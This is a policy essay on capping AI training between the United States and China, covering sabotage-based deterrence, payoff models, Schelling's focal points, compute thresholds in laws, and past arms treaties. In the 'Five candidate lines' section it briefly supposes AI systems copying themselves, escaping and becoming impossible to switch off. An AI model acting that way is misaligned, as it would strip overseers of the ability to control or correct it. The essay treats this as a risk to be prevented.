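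### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states will give up such capabilities by agreement. They object to proposals for a moratorium that would begin once tests found that a model could hack or operate on its own, because "militaries desire precisely these hazardous capabilities" and each side would keep developing them for fear that the other was doing so in secret.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect fear to restrain states in a different way. If the United States came close to a strategic monopoly, China would face either an American government that could dominate it or an AI that nobody controlled. Either could threaten China's survival, so it would sabotage the project before completion, and the United States would do the same to a Chinese project. Since each side knows this, neither would try to gain a monopoly. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or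 MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

A state could begin with espionage and then secretly interfere with a rival's training runs. If that failed, it could turn to open cyberattacks on data centres, then missile strikes, then wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues see no good defence, because data centres above ground can't withstand hypersonic missiles. Underground ones can take three to five times as long to build, and a rival could sabotage them during construction.

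They want governments to make these steps clear to each other in advance and to put data centres far from cities. They also think the threat of attack would give states leverage to demand inspections, meant to prevent the bombing of data centres that only run chatbots. On this view, sabotage might hold AI below some level without a treaty, or push rivals towards accepting a limit that inspectors could check.

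In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument into three claims, assuming the United States leads. The first is that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence (about 70 per cent likely, in his view). The second is that China would then do enough damage to delay the Americans by at least six months (60 per cent), and the third is that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent). Multiplied together, these give about a 25 per cent chance that all three hold. The figures are personal guesses, but they show that a series of likely steps can be unlikely as a whole.

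Detection is one weak point, because Chinese spies could probably follow American progress but might not understand where it was leading. Delaney thinks influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence. Automation also arrives gradually, so a leader could enlarge its training runs a little at a time without giving its rival an obvious moment to strike. He adds that vague threats can still deter. NATO doesn't announce exactly which Russian aircraft it would shoot down, but Russia is more careful than it would be if nobody ever fired.

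Escalation is the more serious problem. An attack on American soil could bring fierce retaliation, perhaps nuclear, and the United States could threaten this in advance. China could lower the risk by starting with cyberattacks and leaving time to negotiate. But the attacks least likely to start a war are also the easiest for a determined AI project to survive.

Heavier attacks might not work either. The United States might continue training in hardened sites or spread it across many places. Delaney replies that AI computing is currently concentrated and fairly easy to damage, and that hardening it would take years, during which China could catch up. Sabotage might also leave the Americans unable to trust their own models for military use.

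The strategy also has conflicting security requirements. Delaney notes that anyone who favours it should not want data centres to have the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals need to be able to see in and interfere. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want developers to keep dangerous model weights away from terrorists, which requires much better security. A data centre that the Chinese state can penetrate but a criminal gang can't is hard to build, particularly when AI is making gangs better at hacking.

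### Whether a lead could be decisive

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that superintelligence would overturn nuclear deterrence. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that a nuclear power could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Delaney points out that a state can keep its nuclear command systems off every network, and that an attack that disabled most of an arsenal could still leave dozens of warheads for retaliation.

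Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, citing viruses before modern medicine. They add that even groundless fears of a first strike could make states quicker to fire in a crisis.

Other sceptics expect espionage to erode any lead. In the example of two countries six months apart, the follower would close most of a five-year gap overnight if it stole the leader's newest weights. Delaney doubts that this would be enough, because China might lack the chips to compete even with the same models. By Epoch AI's estimates, the United States could run about seven copies of a model for every one that China could run.

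If the sceptics are right that these capabilities would not bring world domination, a state gives up less by accepting a cap, but it also has less to fear from its rival's success. The case for a cap then has to rest on something else, such as the risk of losing control of AI.

### Why racing is dangerous for the leader too

Some Americans treat the danger of losing control as a reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that with a healthy lead, the United States could use part of it to work on safety and then negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues think this plan depends on too many things going right. China would have to let the United States finish. The United States would then have to intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses. It would also have to want to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration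 does.

In their view, a country that races risks being overtaken, starting a war and losing control of its own AI. War could start even without a deliberate attack on a data centre. AI can't be counted like missiles, and tests of it are imprecise, so both sides could enter a crisis believing they would win. Automated weapons would leave leaders less time to learn whether they were wrong. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already in dispute.

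As for control, a race takes time and money away from safety research, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together. The leader still faces all of these pressures if it thinks its rival is close behind. It could slow down if its lead were long and secure, as Aschenbrenner hoped, but it would have to know that the lead was secure.

Rendall and colleagues find a common interest here in sharing safety methods rather than capping training. No state benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to give away methods of keeping AI under control. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think guiding AI development may be more feasible than restricting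 it, and that joint safety research might succeed where other plans fail. The leader gives up far less by sharing safety methods than by stopping its training runs, but sharing also achieves less because a rival can accept the methods and keep racing.

### What a cap would do to a lead

A cap at the size of the leader's latest training run would stop the leader there and let the follower reach the same size, narrowing the gap between their best models. But the United States would keep its much larger stock of chips, and could still use far more AI for hacking, weapons and research. If it also kept its controls on chip exports, Beijing could see the cap as a promise to stay in second place, and some in Washington might like it for the same reason.

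The two sides are also likely to want a cap at different times. The follower has good reason to ask for a cap when the gap between them is growing, but the leader then has little reason to agree. If the gap is shrinking, the leader may want to stop while it is still ahead, and the follower would rather wait.

A lead in AI can shrink when rivals use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The practice is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use.

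Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. An unnamed American official said the US government considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Negotiators would have to decide whether a cap on training should also ban distillation. With a ban, Chinese companies would have to close the gap through their own research, with fewer chips. Without one, the cap would hold American companies back while Chinese companies trained on the outputs of American models. The same FLOP limit could therefore preserve the American lead or give much of it away, and the two governments already disagree about which outcome would be fair.

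### Whether fear of a rival's dominance is common ground

Each government might accept that it can't be sure of winning and would rather nobody had the capability than let its rival have it. That is a real shared interest, but it competes with each government's first preference, which is to have the capability alone.

Suppose dominating the other side is worth 100 to a state, being dominated is worth −200, and a world where nobody has the capability is worth 0. A state with a 50 per cent chance of winning the race can expect 50 − 100 = −50, so it prefers a reliable ban. A state with an 80 per cent chance can expect 80 − 40 = 40, so it prefers to race. With these illustrative numbers, a state prefers to race when its chance of winning is above two-thirds.

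Two fairly evenly matched rivals with accurate beliefs would therefore both want a ban, but a clear leader would refuse one. Both rivals would also refuse if each overestimated its own chances at 70 per cent, which proud governments could easily do.

The threat of sabotage is a weaker deterrent than it might seem. If a failed bid returned everyone to the status quo, even a leader that expected to fail would lose nothing by trying. If we use Delaney's 25 per cent as the chance that sabotage stops the bid, the leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning an undisturbed race would hold back only if the harm it suffered from sabotage exceeded 120, which is more than dominance was worth to it. Cyberattacks on a few data centres would hardly do that much harm, though a war could.

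A ban would also need inspectors, even between equally matched states, because if one side complied, the other could secretly build the capability and collect the full 100. Fear of dominance alone therefore creates a prisoner's dilemma.

Fear of losing control has a different effect because it applies to the winner too. If whoever wins has some chance of causing a catastrophe that means a loss of 1,000 for each side, the confident leader prefers a ban to a race once that chance passes 4 per cent. But it would still be tempted to cheat on a rival that complied until the chance reached 10 per cent. A leader that put the risk between those two figures would have good reason to sign an agreement, but because it would also be tempted to cheat, its rival should insist on inspections.

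## Choosing a line that rivals can recognise

Inspectors can report a breach only if both governments have agreed what a breach is. The governments therefore need a bright line, a limit stated so that both sides can tell whether anyone has crossed it. Many limits sound clear but fail that test, and the American economist Thomas Schelling explained why in his work on how enemies keep a war limited while fighting it.

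### Focal points and limits in war

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), first published in 1960, describes some informal experiments on bargaining without communication. In one, two people each wrote down a claim to part of $100 and received it only if their claims totalled no more than $100. Thirty-six of 40 people claimed $50. In another, each player commanded an army and had to choose a line on a map for it to occupy, knowing that overlapping positions would mean a battle. Fourteen of the 22 people who played one commander drew their line along the river on the map, and 14 of those who played the other did the same. The remaining 15 players drew 14 different lines.

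The river was a focal point, an outcome that parties settle on because each expects the other to find it obvious. A focal point can be unfair to one side. In Schelling's games the disadvantaged player usually accepted the focal point anyway, because holding out for something better would probably have left both players with nothing. However, a focal point must be unique. The map also had roads, but a player who chose one couldn't know which road the other would pick.

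Schelling argues that focal points still matter when the parties can talk. A good stopping place is one that a negotiator can defend by asking, "If not here, where?" For example, someone who has been demanding 60 per cent of a prize can fall back to 50 and refuse to move, but if he falls back to 49, the other side will expect him to keep conceding.

The European armies of the Second World War did not use poison gas against each other. They could have adopted a milder rule, such as gas only in defence or only after a warning, which might have been fairer. But each side would have had to guess which rule the other was following, and one wrong guess could have ended restraint altogether. Using no gas at all removed the need to guess. A 1925 treaty had already outlawed chemical weapons in war, though Schelling thinks it only gave both sides an agreement they could keep if they chose. Each side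 held back because the other could retaliate with gas.

Schelling returned to the subject in *Arms and Influence* (1966), which the blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (Isegoria, 2026) quotes at length. He asks why an army that may use ten nuclear weapons may not use eleven. A small atomic bomb may do no more damage than the same explosive power in ordinary bombs, yet everybody treats it as different and expects others to do the same. The United States used none in Korea, and that precedent strengthened the restraint in later wars. Schelling adds that a government wanting to stay free to use nuclear weapons later would have had good reason to use some in Korea, even without any military need, just to stop the tradition from forming.

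Negotiators of a training cap would have time and lawyers, so they could write a more detailed rule than two armies could settle on in battle. But the rule would have to work in a crisis, when one government sees pictures of a new data centre and has a few days to decide whether its rival is cheating.

### Five candidate lines

| Line | All-or-none? | Would both sides name it unprompted? | Does a breach show in time? |
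|---|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence | In wording only | Perhaps, with different meanings | Probably not |
| No AI that improves itself without human approval | In wording only | Scientists have; governments less clearly | Hardly, since it resembles ordinary research |
| No self-copying | Nearly | Probably | Sometimes, but a copy may already be loose |
| No model that gives terrorists a set degree of uplift | No | The fear, but not the degree | Only if testers find it before release |
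| No training above a round number of FLOP | No, but people can count it | American lawmakers would; Chinese regulators might not | Yes, if inspectors can see the chips |

"No superintelligence" is a less clear line than "no gas", because gas is a substance, while superintelligence is a high degree of something that every AI model has to some extent. A company could train a series of models, each slightly better than the last, without any of them being obviously the first superintelligence. American officials have blurred the word further since 2026 by using "super intelligence" for AI in general. If supporters of the ban are right about the danger, the first unmistakable breach might be a system that nobody could switch off.

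A line against unapproved self-improvement depends on what counts as approval. AI already writes most of Google's production code. An engineer who approves a hundred changes a day from one-line summaries has still formally approved them. Rivals observing from outside would find it hard to tell whether research had human approval.

A ban on self-copying comes closest to the simplicity of "no gas", because a model's weights are either on a machine without authorisation or they aren't. *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, lists AI replicating itself and trying to seize control from humans as future risks. Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety have also included unapproved self-copying among their red lines. The ban would need an exception for the copies that companies make every day, which negotiators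 could probably write. Deterrence is a harder problem. The threat of retaliation can restrain an army because the army chooses whether to use gas. An AI's escape probably wouldn't be a government's choice, so the threat could make the government more careful but couldn't deter the AI.

Both governments would probably say they fear AI that helps terrorists build weapons. TC260 warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Almost no government disputes the biological part of that concern, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. But models can give more or less of this help, which makes a limit hard to apply. If the parties banned any model that at least doubled a novice's chance of growing a pathogen, two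 honest teams might test the same model and find that it multiplied the chance by 1.8 and by 2.3, one result under the limit and the other over it. If the developer had already published the model's weights, nobody could take them back while the teams resolved the disagreement.

A FLOP limit is also a matter of degree. Nothing special happens to a model when its training passes 10^26 operations, so Schelling's question about the eleventh bomb applies to the next operation too. His argument strictly favours zero, the only amount that differs in kind from the others, but a ban on all training would include harmless systems such as spam filters. A FLOP limit has the advantages that people can count operations and that there are few round numbers to choose from, so nobody would hold out for 1.3 × 10^26 rather than 10^26. Choosing between 10^25 and 10^26 is harder because both are equally round,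 and the strict caps in published proposals range from 10^24 to 10^27. The largest training run so far would be another natural stopping place, but outsiders can often only estimate its size.

### A forecast that turns out wrong

Suppose the United States and China agree that no model may score above 40 on a joint test of unaided AI research. (All the numbers here are illustrative.) Scores have been rising by about 10 points with each tenfold increase in training compute. An American company plans a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, forecasts a score of 35 and tells the Chinese inspectors. The run takes 30,000 chips about 290 days, and the finished model scores 42.

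Nobody meant to break the agreement, but the forbidden model now exists. The United States could offer to delete it, but couldn't prove that no copy survived. Locking the weights away under joint guard wouldn't rule out other copies either. The company could dispute the result, perhaps by arguing that some of the test questions had leaked into its training data. Or the parties could let the model pass and raise the limit to 45, but then China might reasonably expect the next one to score 47. Chinese officials would also have to decide whether the forecast had been honest, since a company that wanted to cheat could have given the same one.

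Accidents like this would be common. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points, a run with a forecast of 35 has a 16 per cent chance of ending above 40. With ten such runs and independent errors, the chance of at least one accidental breach is 82 per cent. To bring that chance below 5 per cent, companies would have to keep to runs with forecasts of 27 or less, which on this trend means about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The parties would end up with something very like a compute limit anyway. Testing the model during the run would give some warning, but post-training could still raise its score after the last test.

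Now suppose the agreement limits every run to 10^26 FLOP instead. China could object as soon as the company announced its plan. If the company went ahead, the run would pass the limit on day 97, with more than six months of training left, and the parties could still stop it. They would argue about how many chips had run and for how long, without judging anyone's forecast or motives. This assumes that inspectors know about the chips, and a country that meant to cheat would try to hide them.

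The compute line fails in a different way. A run exactly at the limit would have a forecast score of about 30, with a 2.5 per cent chance of ending above 40. If it did, a dangerous model would exist without anyone having broken the agreement. China could ask for a lower limit in future but would have no grounds to demand anything about this model. The limit would also forbid a much larger model even if it scored only 20.

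### One number, different reasons

An agreement can therefore cap training at a specific number and justify the cap by the danger it is meant to prevent. No government would give up valuable AI for the sake of 10^26, which means nothing by itself, but it might do so to prevent a catastrophe. Engineers can then use the number to determine when to stop training, and inspectors can use it to determine when to object.

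Two governments could agree to the same training cap for different reasons, one mainly because it fears terrorists and the other because it fears losing control of AI. That would make a first agreement easier to reach but harder to revise. The government worried about terrorists might want a much lower cap than the other, and each could accuse the other of changing the cap's purpose. If the agreement named the danger it was meant to prevent, they would at least have a stated purpose to refer to in that dispute.

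### How far laws agree on 10^26

A threshold of 10^26 operations has an advantage over other candidates because governments already use it. According to *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024), President Biden's 2023 executive order applied extra scrutiny to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The order also set a separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump has since rescinded the order.

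South Korea chose its threshold partly with the American one in mind. A notice for the law's enforcement decree classed systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP as "high-performance AI", according to the law firm Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Their operators may have to manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life. The signed decree left out some provisions from the drafting stage, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*. The figure seems to have survived, because the US Commerce Department still lists it in the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide to the rules in force since 22 January 2026. The guide also lists two other criteria, state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights.

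In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act to get comments before formally introducing a bill (Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, which largely matches legislation in California, New York and Illinois (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Developers with revenue above $50 million would have to publish reports on new frontier models and disclose serious safety incidents. The largest developers would also have to hire licensed auditors. Training runs above 10^26 operations would trigger these duties but remain legal.

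China is harder to fit into this pattern. GCSP places a special tier of the TC260 framework near 10^26, but version 1.0 contains no such number. It calls for the registration of systems whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached "a certain threshold", which it does not specify. According to SESEC's summary, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, version 2.0, from September 2025, sorts risks into five levels by how people use the AI, how intelligent it is and how widely it operates. The summary mentions no compute figure. A later draft standard, described in China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*, also has five levels, for AI applications. Chinese regulators seem to care more about what an AI system is for than about how much computing went into it.

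So 10^26 is a focal point for American lawmakers and South Korea, but there is little sign yet that it is one for China. The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold, 10^25.

### Whether a reporting threshold can become a ceiling

Schelling observes that long negotiations often end by following precedent, with the parties accepting a share they had agreed in an earlier, logically irrelevant negotiation. Contributors to a relief agency in the 1940s argued over many formulas and settled on 1 per cent of gross national product, which was also what the United States wanted. China might likewise accept a number that originated in the United States if no other seemed more natural.

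Developers have already trained past 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used five times that much. Each new model above 10^26 makes that number a less convincing place to stop, whereas the restraint on nuclear weapons grew stronger with each year in which nobody used them. A ceiling there would either outlaw existing products or need an exception for them, and other companies would soon ask for exceptions too. It could also stop American companies at once while leaving Chinese ones room to grow, since Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used only about a seventeenth of 10^26 FLOP.

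Lawmakers can set a rough reporting threshold, because a company caught by mistake only has to do some paperwork. But if a ceiling is too low, a country loses useful models. Companies would also try much harder to avoid a ceiling, for instance by moving work into distillation if the count left it out. Under a ceiling, small differences in how operations are counted would start to matter. The 2023 order counted integer operations as well as floating-point ones, while the Korean notice mentions only floating-point operations. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* even gave the American threshold as a speed, in operations per second.

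One way round these problems is to set two thresholds. Keep the Future Human would require developers to register training runs above 10^25 FLOP and would cap runs at 10^27. Inspectors could then practise measuring compute on runs that nobody wanted to stop. The Strategic Foresight Group, whose work the GCSP article describes, suggests a band from 10^26 to 10^27, combined with evidence of capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art. That could work for deciding which models to examine more closely, but as a ceiling it would leave the parties arguing over whether a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP was allowed.

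Extra criteria can also weaken a focal point. In one of Schelling's experiments, two people had to share a tax bill without conferring, and most split it in proportion to their incomes. When he added details such as family size and spending habits, most split it equally instead. A cap with several tests of danger might be more sensible than a single number, but harder for both sides to interpret the same way.

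### Outdated numbers and vague words

Because algorithms keep improving, a cap meant to hold ability steady would have to keep falling. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every 8.4 months, the cap would have to fall tenfold every 28 months. At the fastest rate Barnett collects, it would have to fall tenfold in under seven months.

Every revision would reopen the question of where to stop. The parties could agree on a schedule in advance to avoid changing the limit under pressure, but nobody knows the right pace. The expert panel that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose could act quickly, as the European Commission can when it changes the AI Act's thresholds without a full vote of Parliament. It would also keep a large safety margin, because capability tests are imprecise.

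Schelling's experiments give some reason to think a panel could settle where to draw the line even if its number was debatable. In one, the owner and the finder of a lost $16 had to agree on a reward, and a mediator suggested $5. All 15 people who played the game accepted, probably because each expected the other to. However, the mediator had no stake in the outcome, which would hardly be true of a panel chosen by Washington and Beijing.

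A ban on superintelligence would never need an updated numerical limit, but Beijing and Washington could each sign it with a different meaning in mind. They already use different names for their dialogue on AI. Beijing might take "superintelligence" to mean any system that humans cannot control, while Washington might take it to mean only a system that outperforms human experts at nearly everything. Each could then honestly believe that its own project was legal and its rival's was not.

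Ambiguity has sometimes made agreement possible, though. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States acknowledged, without endorsing, the Chinese position that there is one China and that Taiwan is part of it. The wording let the two countries improve relations while they still disagreed about Taiwan. Similar vagueness could help them agree on how to describe the danger that justifies a training cap, since each government would have to defend the agreement at home. It would be much less useful in the clause that defines when a company must stop training.

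## What past arms agreements show about shared threats

Rival governments have agreed to limit weapons before, and their treaties give some idea of how much a shared fear can lead them to concede. The parties to the six treaties below feared different things, and what they gave up ranged from prized battleships to weapons they barely wanted.

| Agreement | Shared danger | What the parties gave up | Its use to them | How they checked |
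|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | A ruinously expensive building race | Battleships above fixed totals | High | Spies and newspapers |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Radioactive fallout | Nuclear tests, except underground | Modest, since they could test underground | Their own instruments |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | More nuclear-armed states | The right to acquire nuclear weapons, for states without them | High for some | International inspectors at civilian plants |
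| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | A race between missiles and defences | Nationwide missile defence | Doubtful, since it worked poorly | Satellites |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Disease that nobody could contain | All biological weapons | Low for Washington, higher for Moscow | No inspections |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Gas warfare | All chemical weapons | Falling | Inspectors, including at private factories |

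### Ships, tests, missile defences and new nuclear states

The Washington Naval Treaty comes closest to a cap on a weapon that its owners prized. After the First World War, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy faced a naval building race that none of them wanted to pay for. They agreed to limit their battleships to 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan and less for France and Italy. The limits held for over a decade, but the navies competed in cruisers instead, because the treaty restricted the size of each cruiser and not the number. Japan came to resent its lower total, gave notice in 1934 and left the treaty two years later. China might come to resent a training cap in the same way, since the United States would keep far more chips.

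By the late 1950s, nuclear tests in the open air were putting radioactive strontium into milk and children's teeth. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the air, in space and under water. The ban didn't cover underground tests because the three countries couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow. The treaty removed most of the fallout but left the weapons programmes largely intact, and both superpowers carried out more tests after it than before.

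Missile defences worried both superpowers because each would respond to the other's defences by building more missiles. The 1972 treaty limited each side to two sites with 100 interceptors apiece. Fear of an arms race was only part of the motive. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) shows that the Nixon administration wanted disarmament, stability and advantage from the same negotiation. China could suspect the same mixed motives behind an American proposal for a cap on AI training, even if the danger was real.

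The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly restrained states that had no nuclear weapons. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal from 1946, would have put all dangerous nuclear activity under an international body. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that the 1968 treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. They then had a common interest in stopping other states from getting nuclear weapons. The five states that had already tested a bomb kept their weapons in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament, which they have never fulfilled.

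### Germs and gas

Of these weapons, biological ones pose the danger most like losing control of an AI. In November 1969, Nixon gave up the whole American biological arsenal, citing "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" (*Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, 1969). For chemical weapons, he promised only that the United States wouldn't use them first. His defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had already told staff to stop using a single term for the two programmes, according to the US State Department's guide to the declassified papers, *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*.

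Giving up biological weapons was a sacrifice in one sense. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* notes that the programme had just reached fruition after 25 years of work, and the United States destroyed the entire stockpile within about three years. But the country could still deter attacks with nuclear weapons, and it had little to gain from showing poorer states how to make a cheap substitute. Biological weapons were also slow to act and depended on the weather. Since Nixon's generals could manage without them, it's hard to tell how much fear of these weapons influenced his decision.

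Soviet diplomats expressed the same fear. In a United Nations debate in 1969, a delegate quoted a letter from the socialist countries warning that mankind might fall victim to chemical and bacteriological war. The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme, much of it inside an organisation posing as a civilian drug maker. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and the programme continued. Some of its scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too, as one would expect in an assurance game without inspections.

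The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, doubts that hostile states will ever limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals, and complains that Washington tends to overlook violations to preserve an agreement. The Soviet germ programme fits that view well. The ban on chemical weapons fits it less well, though states took a long time to agree to it. In a conversation recorded in the US State Department's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976*, one diplomat favoured a partial ban because Moscow was reluctant to accept inspectors on its soil. States agreed to a full ban with inspections in 1993, when the Cold War was over and gas mattered less to modern armies. By 2023 its members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared. Syria joined in 2013 but continued to use chemical weapons.

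### How states answered the fear of nuclear terrorism

Terrorists can't enrich enough uranium for a bomb, so they would have to steal or buy tens of kilograms of it already enriched. That became a pressing worry in 1991, when the Soviet Union broke up and left warheads in four countries and bomb material at many poorly guarded sites. The September 2001 attacks increased that worry. In February 2004 the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad, and in April the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. The United States, Russia and China all voted for it, so they clearly shared the fear of nuclear terrorism.

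Resolution 1540 bars every member of the United Nations from helping non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Members must also criminalize the acquisition of these weapons by non-state actors, account for and guard dangerous materials, and police their borders and exports. A committee collects reports on what each state has done, but it doesn't carry out inspections. The resolution didn't require any state to give up warheads, and a separate clause preserved states' existing rights and duties under the weapons treaties, so the United States can lawfully keep plutonium weapons that non-state actors are forbidden to acquire.

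Governments spent their money in the same way. Under a programme that Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar began in 1991, the United States paid for fences, alarms and secure storage in the former Soviet Union. In 1994 it flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan. Four summits between 2010 and 2016 led more countries to give up civilian material that could be used in a bomb. The summits largely left out military stocks, which make up most of the world's supply of such material.

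Arsenals did shrink over the same period, and the United States paid for some of the dismantling. But the cuts resulted from the end of the Cold War and from treaties about the nuclear balance between Washington and Moscow. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan handed over the Soviet warheads on their territory, mainly because other governments didn't want three new nuclear states. In 2007 Nunn and three other elder statesmen, including Henry Kissinger, called for a world without nuclear weapons, partly because deterrence wouldn't work on terrorists. Governments praised the goal but kept their weapons. The last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads expired in February 2026, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*.

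Fear of terrorists has even been a reason to abandon an arms limit. When President George W. Bush announced in 2001 that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, he said the treaty stopped the country from defending itself against missiles from terrorists and rogue states.

The most likely explanation is that states had an easier remedy. They could lock up uranium to keep it from terrorists without weakening their own deterrents. If AI follows the same pattern, governments that fear terrorists will restrict access to dangerous models and materials but keep training larger models themselves. Fear of terrorism would then lead to something like Resolution 1540 long before it led to a cap on training.

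The comparison with uranium fails because AI models can be copied. A thief who steals uranium has only what he took, but a published model stays available to everyone. A state can guard its own uranium whatever its neighbours do, but guarding its own models achieves little if a company elsewhere publishes an equally capable one a few months later. The risk of terrorism is therefore a stronger argument for capping AI training than it ever was for limiting nuclear arsenals, because a dangerous capability that several companies have trained is likely to leak eventually. Even so, states would give up less by banning the publication of such models than by banning their training.

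Resolution 1540 requires governments to regulate people and firms on their own territory. Because AI developers are private firms, governments could similarly cap what these companies train while exempting their own military projects.

### Why arms control is rare

Arms races are expensive, so two rivals should be able to agree on the outcome a race would have produced and save the money. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that they seldom do because the inspections that would prove compliance also reveal other military information. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain the rarity, since a state could dispel it by letting inspectors in if that didn't put its security at risk. But a visit that confirms a base holds no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base.

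In the model, one state may arm, and the other may respond by attacking or arming too. This can rule out a deal, as in the following example with invented numbers. Everything in dispute is worth 100. A war now would leave the inspecting state with 80 and the inspected state with 10, and destroy the other 10. If the inspected state armed successfully, it could get 70. It loses 1 with each secret attempt to arm, and each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success.

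Cheating therefore gains the state 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5 on average. The other side can offer at most 10 for compliance, which is the amount a war would destroy. A state that cheats loses that reward if its attempt succeeds, because the new weapons become known, or if the attempt fails and spies detect it. If spies detect a fraction t of failed attempts, the expected loss is (0.1 + 0.9t) × 10, which reaches 5 when t is about 44 per cent. If spies and satellites can achieve that detection rate, the two states can make a deal without inspectors.

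If they can't, the inspected state has to admit inspectors, and a second condition applies. That state could expel the inspectors and arm openly, which would be worth 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 15. It won't accept less than that, so at most 85 remains for the other state. If inspectors learn enough to raise the value of war to the other state from 80 to more than 85, no division of the 100 satisfies both. Faster arming makes both conditions harder to meet. If the chance of success per attempt is 15 per cent instead of 10, the required detection rate without inspectors rises to 76 per cent, and the most that can remain for the other state falls to 82.

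The starkest example is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors' visits to presidential palaces and to the security office that both protected Saddam Hussein and had hidden the programmes. Saddam had good reason to keep inspectors away, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used the inspections to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

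Between the world wars, governments could limit battleships because the ships took years to build and spies could see them under construction. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspections, which Britain refused. Its navy feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks had run, a shortage the minister in charge called the "bareness of the cupboard".

In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a ban on intermediate-range missiles, which were small and mobile enough to escape detection by satellites. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept them either. The 1987 treaty allowed narrower inspections and a sensor at one factory that could detect whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted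 ones.

Coe and Vaynman's three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, and the evidence includes what officials wrote at the time. But the missile treaty also shows a weakness in the theory. Procedures improved, but Soviet leaders also concluded that their generals had been hiding waste and incompetence more than vital secrets. Leaders who want a treaty may simply judge inspection to be less risky. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), gives politics a larger role, arguing that leadership changes and social unrest can make arms control possible.

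### Weapons that resemble civilian goods

Some technologies make this bargain much harder than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) sort technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Wide use matters because inspectors then see more secrets. In what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", military and civilian versions look alike and both are widespread, so states need close inspection, but it would reveal too much for them to allow it.

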